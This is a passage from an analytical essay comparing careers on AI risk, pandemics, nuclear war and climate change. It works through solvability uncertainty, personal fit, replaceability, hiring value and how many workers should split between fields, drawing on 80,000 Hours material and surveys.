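With tenfold uncertainty about each input, the leader is really ahead 91% of the time when the gap is a factor of 100, 84% when it is a factor of 30, and 68% when it is a factor of five. A fivefold gap would be as reliable as a hundredfold one only if the estimator knew each of the six inputs to within a factor of about 2.2, and nobody knows the solvability of any of these risks that precisely.

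Some errors would cancel in a single calculator of the kind Hassan had in mind, because inputs such as the number of people at stake would be the same for each risk. The other main inputs would still differ, so a fivefold threshold looks too low for someone who wants to be confident. It may be enough for someone who would lose nothing by choosing either option, because a 68% chance of being right is better than 50%.

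AI's lead over pandemics passes Hassan's test but not 80,000 Hours' test. Its lead over nuclear war passes both tests with Ord's probabilities, but with the tournament specialists' figures the gap is only 18, which 80,000 Hours would call close. Its lead over climate change passes both tests easily.

80,000 Hours' scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the true differences are so large either. It has two informal reasons for shrinking them. A very high score may contain a mistake, and the future is unpredictable enough that work on an unpromising problem might turn out to be very useful.

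### Which input would repay more research?

Solvability looks like the best factor to examine first for AI and pandemics. 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it depends on the future, while the others mostly describe the present. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10% to 100% of a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% of one where it is slow. Giving all four risks the same 5% could therefore hide up to a hundredfold difference in solvability.

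If solvability is uncertain by a factor of ten for both AI and pandemics, learning its true value for each would have about a 12% chance of reversing a tenfold gap. More work on the probabilities could in principle be just as useful, but months of debate in the tournament barely changed anyone's estimates. Headcounts are easier to improve, but a better headcount helps only if the estimator also knows what doubling that group would achieve, so the two need to be studied together.

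Researchers could ask specialists in each field which projects a doubled workforce would take on and how much of the risk those projects would remove. They could also examine past growth. The AI safety workforce's apparent growth from 400 to 1,100 is nearly one and a half doublings, so at 5% per doubling the extra people should have removed about 7% of the risk. Nobody could measure that reduction directly, but an evaluator could check what the newcomers worked on and whether AI companies or governments used any of it.

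Solvability matters less for the comparison with nuclear war. AI leads nuclear work by a factor of 330, while the solvability of nuclear risk can rise at most twentyfold, from 5% to 100%. Even if one doubling of effort would eliminate the nuclear risk, AI's solvability would also have to be as low as 0.3% for the two to be equal in value. A better estimate of the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would permanently destroy humanity's potential could change the ranking more, because published estimates disagree most on that step.

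Research on any single climate input is unlikely to change the ranking. Even if every climate input takes its most favourable value, a worker-year on climate change averts about a thirtieth as much existential risk as the middle estimate for a worker-year on AI.

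## Does the ranking hold for a particular person, or for many people at once?

Even an accurate ranking would apply only to an average worker who joins a field without displacing anyone. A real applicant may suit one field much better than another, and may take a job that someone else would have done almost as well.

### Two multipliers

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. If *f* is fit and *c* is the share of the work that nobody else would have done, the earlier formula for one more worker becomes

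*f* × *c* × *r* × *s* / (*N* × ln 2)

where *r* is the risk, *s* the share solved per doubling and *N* the present workforce.

The two multipliers are connected. If the runner-up for a job has a fit of *g*, the person hired adds only *f* − *g*, so *c* is (*f* − *g*) / *f*. Suppose the runner-up is average, with a fit of 1. Someone with a fit of 1.2 then adds 0.2, and someone with a fit of 1.5 adds 0.5. Being 25% more productive makes the second person 2.5 times as valuable. (If the runner-up finds other useful work on the same risk, *c* is higher.)

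80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who would be average in one job and in the top 30% in another. If the top 30% produce twice the average, the second job could be the better choice even if the first is up to twice as valuable for an average worker. It has also claimed that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If people could predict differences that large, personal fit could easily offset AI's tenfold lead over pandemics.

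### How unequal is productivity?

In a study of leading performers that 80,000 Hours cites, the top 10% made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. Each person in the top tenth therefore produced five times the average. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses similar data from Norwegian universities and puts the median researcher at 0.65 to 0.7 times the average, so the top tenth produce about seven times the median. Only a few people at the very top reach 10 to 100 times. (The Pareto version of the microdoom model, in which a tenth of the workers supply nine tenths of the effort, is more unequal than these data.)

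Other kinds of work vary a lot in how much of the output comes from the top performers. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two thirds of the total market value, according to Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that in many regular jobs, the top 10% of workers produce only about a quarter of the output.

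Past output also overstates how much of the difference between people could have been predicted, just as lottery winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket has the same chance. The clearest evidence of predictable differences is in science, where high-school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. Prediction is weaker in most jobs. The best selection method listed in 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, the structured interview, has a correlation of only 0.42 with performance, compared with 0.07 for years of experience.

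A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose output is lognormal and the top tenth produce half of it, and suppose a test has a correlation of 0.4 with the logarithm of output:

| Percentile | Output of the person who really is at this percentile, compared with the median | Expected output of the person whom the test puts there, compared with someone it puts in the middle |
|---|---|---|
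| 90th | 5 times | 1.9 times |
| 99th | 20 times | 3.3 times |
| 99.9th | 53 times | 4.9 times |

A promising applicant might reasonably expect to be two or three times as productive as a typical one, but not 50 times. Someone with a long record in the same job can be more confident.

It isn't clear how well these data carry over to reducing risk. Citations pile up on papers that are already famous, so they may exaggerate differences in ability, and a researcher can publish a great deal without making anyone safer. But some work on these risks requires every step in a series to succeed, which can magnify small differences in ability. If a policy campaign has ten such steps, a team with a 90% chance at each step succeeds about 35% of the time, while one with a 95% chance succeeds about 60%. An unusually productive person also does more damage than an average one if the project is harmful.

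### Should a nuclear specialist move to AI?

Suppose an adviser has spent 20 years on arms control and knows the American and Russian officials personally. She is three times as productive as the average nuclear specialist, and half of her work would go undone if she left (*c* = 0.5), so her combined multiplier is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In AI she would start with few contacts. If her fit there is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3, her combined multiplier is 0.15. She should stay unless an average worker achieves more than ten times as much on AI as on nuclear war.

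Suppose a younger analyst has three years of general policy experience. She is an average nuclear specialist, and others could do most of her work, so her multiplier there is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. In AI policy she would also be average but harder to replace, so her multiplier would be 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the 0.5 has some support. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists people with policy experience among the hardest to find and reports that one to three years of it is plenty.

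The best choice for each woman depends on which estimates of the risks and workforces we use:

| Risk estimates and workforces | AI's lead for an average worker | Experienced adviser | Younger analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament specialists' extinction figures, counting only field specialists | 1.5 times | Stay: 7 times better | Move: 2.5 times better |
| Tournament specialists' extinction figures, wider workforces | 18 times | Move: 1.8 times better | Move: 30 times better |
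| Ord's figures, counting only field specialists | 27 times | Move: 2.7 times better | Move: 45 times better |
| Ord's figures, wider workforces | 330 times | Move: 33 times better | Move: 550 times better |

The adviser should clearly stay in her job if the first row's figures are right, and clearly move if the last row's are. The middle two rows are close calls, given how uncertain the inputs are, and changing career would also take her some time. She may also be overestimating how well she would do after moving. 80,000 Hours cites a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the rankings after another firm hired them, even though they stayed in the same profession. Their old teams had apparently contributed to their success.

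Predictable differences in fit are usually too small to cancel a 330-fold gap between problems but large enough to decide between AI and pandemics. Two claims from 80,000 Hours can therefore both be true. *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future* calls the choice of problem "probably the largest factor" in a person's impact, while *Personal fit* says fit is often the most important factor once someone has found some promising paths. 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact* adds that someone who changes problems may become less sure of their fit.

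### What is a hire worth to an employer?

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years, and to say how much money they would need to make up for the loss. Many answered hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some answered millions.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* warns job seekers not to rely on the values organisations give for recent hires. It says mistakes are likely, since most respondents seem to have thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes. Organisations that can raise money easily would also give high figures, because an extra dollar is worth little to them. The figures also include the benefit of not having to find a replacement, which doesn't give a new person a reason to apply.

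Small differences between candidates can matter a lot once an employer subtracts the cost of managing each candidate. Suppose one would produce $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. The first is then worth $50,000 a year and the second $10,000.

A later survey separated the value of a particular person from the value of filling the job. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* gives these average answers from 25 leaders in the effective altruism community:

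| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| First figure as a share of the second | 33% | 31% |

The last row is an estimate of *c*, and it is close to the Pennsylvania student's guess of 30%. This is weak support, because answers to these questions typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, some leaders found the questions too difficult, and most of the organisations worked on building the community rather than on any of the four risks.

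The average applicant adds far less than a third of the value of a filled post, because most applicants don't get the job. If 100 equally promising people apply for a junior post, each has a 1% chance of being the best, so the hundredth adds about 1% of $88,737, or $900, to the expected value of the hire. Filling a post that would otherwise stay empty is worth 300 times as much.

### Are applicants or jobs scarcer?

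AI safety has many junior applicants but a shortage of experienced people. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. They therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits held them back.

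A post can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements, and many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Its author had been in the field for only four months and drew heavily on material from a few organisations, including MATS, but these observations fit the interviews.

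One more beginner may therefore add almost nothing, while a suitable senior person may add more than the formula implies. Suppose a research manager of average productivity lets an organisation employ three beginners, each 0.3 times as productive as the average, who would otherwise have no job in the field. The four of them add as much as 1.9 average workers. Good heads of operations could have a similar effect, since an organisation may be unable to grow without one. Grant-makers are scarce too. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and they pass over promising projects because they lack time to assess them.

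There is much less evidence for biosecurity. The 2026 forum post claims that people are the main constraint, and early that year the Oxford Biosecurity Group was recruiting for a database of people interested in leading projects or starting organisations. Nobody seems to have published figures on vacancies or applicants. The field may be short of founders and still have plenty of applicants for junior jobs, so an estimator should not assume that *c* is higher there than in AI safety.

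### How should many workers divide themselves?

A group achieves the most when *r* × *s* / *N* is equal for both risks, because otherwise someone could do more good by switching. The best split is therefore

*N*A / *N*B = (*r*A × *s*A) / (*r*B × *s*B)

Ord's risk for AI is three times his risk for engineered pandemics. If both are equally solvable, three quarters of the workers should go to AI. This table divides 4,000 workers, assuming that each doubling removes 5% of either risk over a 30-year career:

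| Workers on AI | Workers on pandemics | Microdooms averted by one more worker-year on AI | Microdooms averted by one more worker-year on pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3,600 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The leaders in the 2024 survey came close to the same ratio when they divided the community's money among many causes. On average they gave 26.8% to AI and 8.2% to biosecurity, or 3.3 to 1. The similarity may be a coincidence, since individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%.

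The best split of workers between fields also depends on who is good at what. *Personal fit*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who coordinate should consider comparative advantage, so a person may do more for the group in a job that suits them less. Suppose one manager would be three times as productive as the average worker in AI safety and twice as productive in biosecurity, while another would be twice as productive in AI safety but half as productive in biosecurity. If the two fields are equally valuable at the margin, the first manager should take the biosecurity job and the second the AI safety job, because together they would then produce as much as four average workers, rather than 3.5 if they swapped.

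### When a thousand people take the same advice

Advice that is right for one person can be wrong for many people at once, because each person who follows it reduces the advantage of the recommended field. If we count only specialists (1,100 in AI safety and 160 in biosecurity), one more worker achieves about twice as much in biosecurity as in AI safety, so an adviser would recommend biosecurity to a typical newcomer.

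After about 207 people had done so, the two fields would be equally good. If 1,000 people did so, the next person would achieve only a third as much in biosecurity as in AI safety. The group would do better to split up:

| Where 1,000 newcomers go | Microdooms averted over their careers |
|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 4,700 |
| All to biosecurity | 4,800 |
| 595 to AI safety and 405 to biosecurity | 6,200 |

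A thousand followers is not an absurd number. 80,000 Hours' newsletter has more than 500,000 subscribers, so one in 500 would be enough.

If people joined one at a time and always knew the latest headcounts, each could choose the better field and they would end up close to the best split. But training takes years and published headcounts are out of date, so many people may respond to the same shortage at once. An adviser with a large audience should therefore recommend a split across fields, or at least say how many more people a field needs.

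Crowding matters much less when the gap between fields is large. Using the wider workforce estimates of 3,000 for AI and 10,000 for pandemics, all 1,000 newcomers would add more value in AI, which would stay ahead of pandemics until it had 30,000 workers. On Ord's figures, AI would stay ahead of nuclear war until it had a million workers. These limits assume that organisations could supervise all the newcomers, which they currently can't.

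### Spreading out in order to learn

For a group that wants the largest expected reduction in risk, the best split of workers follows from the average value of *r* × *s* for each risk, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to spread out. Uncertainty does justify more spreading if early workers can find out which fields are better than they look. 80,000 Hours argues that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

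Suppose a worker in a familiar field does one unit of good a year. In an unexplored field, there is a 90% chance that a worker would do 0.1 units a year and a 10% chance of 5 units, for an average of 0.59. If ten people explore it for two years, they give up about eight units in expectation. But if the field turns out to be good, 100 people could work there for the next ten years and do 4,000 units more than in the familiar field. A 10% chance of that is worth 400 units. Diminishing returns would lower this figure, but exploring would still be worthwhile even if it were much lower.

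Most of that benefit comes from the people who move later, so exploring is worth much more to a coordinated group than to someone whose findings nobody will use. The benefit also depends on whether the explorers can recognise a good field. They would have to judge by the projects they found and how others used them, because nobody can measure the fall in risk. They might learn that a field has almost nothing for newcomers to do, but they probably couldn't distinguish a field where doubling the effort removes 5% of the risk from one where it removes 2%.
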